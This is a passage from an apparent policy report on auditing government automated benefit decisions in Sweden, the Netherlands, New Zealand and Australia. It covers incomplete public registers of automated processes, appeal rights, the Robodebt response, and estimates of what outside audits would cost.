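The auditors had asked the government to instruct the Agency for Digital Government to develop guidance on running automated processes. In February 2021 the government replied that agencies could largely develop this work themselves and that no special instruction was necessary. It said it would follow up the other criticisms through its normal supervision of the agencies, and declared the matter closed. No member of parliament proposed anything further, and in April the committee recommended filing the report.

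One member did ask the social insurance minister how the government would ensure that the benefits agency followed the auditors' advice. The question and answer appear in Socialdepartementet's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och beivrande av fusk*, under a heading about cheating. The minister stressed that payments must be correct and go only to the people they are meant for. Politicians who read an audit mainly as a warning about fraud may pay less attention to people the program has underpaid.

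The audit office, called Riksrevisionen in Swedish, follows up each performance audit after four or five years to check whether anyone acted on it. Riksrevisionen (2024) found that most audits had led to some action but that problems often remained. That report covered audits completed by March 2020, so it did not include the one on automation, which was completed eight months later.

A later audit suggests that Swedish agencies still struggle to find their own mistakes. The government agreed in its reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (2025/26 parliamentary year), that weak preventive work at its agencies creates a clear risk of ethnic discrimination going undetected. The audit covered agency decisions in general, so it doesn't show whether checks on computer decisions have improved.

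In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using, and six failed its basic requirements. Nine is too few to show how many of the government's other algorithms would fail, but an agency whose algorithm fails this kind of test has a specific fault to repair. The audit didn't settle what a proper human check involves, and the Dutch data protection authority was still consulting on that in 2025.

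### An auditor needs a complete list

Auditors can sample decisions only from programs they know about, and public lists of these programs can be incomplete. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development told its minister in a 2024 briefing, later released, that it used automated decision-making in 33 processes (Ministry of Social Development, 2025). In October 2025, its website listed only two, for child support and for renewing Jobseeker Support after 26 weeks.

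The ministry may not have broken its own rules. The version of its Standard attached to a companion briefing required it to publish automated decisions only after identifying them, assessing them against the Standard and approving them. The ministry may never have assessed older programs this way, so they could stay off the list.

An auditor who started from the website would have seen only 2 of the 33 processes (6%), and those two were probably better documented than most. Both had a completed compliance checklist, which the Ministry of Social Development released on request. Some of the other 31 may have been minor, but the auditor would have had to examine them to find out.

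Australian agencies' disclosures about AI and automation are spread across many websites. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets federal rules for government technology, requires agencies to publish statements about how they use AI. Carney reports that these statements have no standard form or common portal, and cites researchers who found in February 2026 that compliance was patchy. Services Australia, which pays benefits, also covers automation without AI in its statement, but names only the kinds of work it may automate. The privacy policies required from 10 December will show that an agency uses automated decisions, but not how the programs work.

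The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle. But the government rejected the commission's further call to end the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information law. A future government could therefore keep some of the most useful details of a similar scheme secret in cabinet papers.

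Larger French agencies must publish their program rules, which are more useful to an auditor than a bare list, though each agency publishes its own. The single register in Chaney's bill, with the Ombudsman as auditor, is the best of these arrangements on paper. The Swedish auditors had no such starting point, so they had to ask agencies what they used. Of the 14 agencies they contacted, one never answered and the other 13 reported a total of 112 automated decision processes.

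A good register would also include programs whose results nobody can appeal. Australia has long used a formula, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to decide how much help an unemployed person gets. Its output doesn't count as a decision that the person can challenge, and the government has published no figures on its accuracy. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the formula. Carney also argues that a tool for choosing whom to investigate for fraud shouldn't give each person a right to appeal, because being chosen by the tool does no more harm than being chosen by an investigator. He wants regulators to check such tools for bias instead, which they can do only if they know the tools exist.

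Agencies have little reason to keep a register complete unless they face consequences for omissions. A law could suspend an agency's power to refuse, cut or stop payments using a computer program until the agency lists the program, the number of decisions it makes each year and the date of its last audit.

### Who pays

Governments pay for nearly all of these checks, including those that expose their mistakes. An Australian claimant can take a social security case to the tribunal for free, but a court case usually needs a lawyer. Carney warns that nothing in the law guarantees legal aid enough money for test cases, or stops a future government from barring legal aid commissions from bringing them. If the case that ended Robodebt cost A$1 million, which is a guess, that would be less than a thousandth of what the scheme eventually cost the government.

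Sweden's audit office is independent and reports to parliament. The auditor general chooses what to examine, and agencies must supply whatever information the office requests. This protects the office from ministers who want to avoid scrutiny, but it doesn't guarantee that the office will examine benefits. The office checks the accounts of more than 200 public bodies a year, and its 2024 report followed up 39 performance audits on many subjects. It has to weigh an audit of automated decisions against audits of other government work.

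New Zealand's ministry pays its own teams to carry out compliance reviews. It rejected outside reviews partly because of their cost, but gave no estimate. Suppose outside auditors covered all 33 processes every three years, checking 1,000 decisions in each process and spending an hour on each decision. This would take 11,000 hours a year, or a little over seven full-time staff. At NZ$100,000 each, they would cost about NZ$730,000 a year, around 2% of the average yearly savings the ministry forecast from its 2025 automation package.

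If requesting payslips and other evidence meant each case took three hours, the cost would triple, but it would still be about 7% of the savings. The ministry's other objection, that skilled reviewers are scarce, is stronger. A small country might need several years to train enough of them, so the auditors could start with the programs that stop payments.
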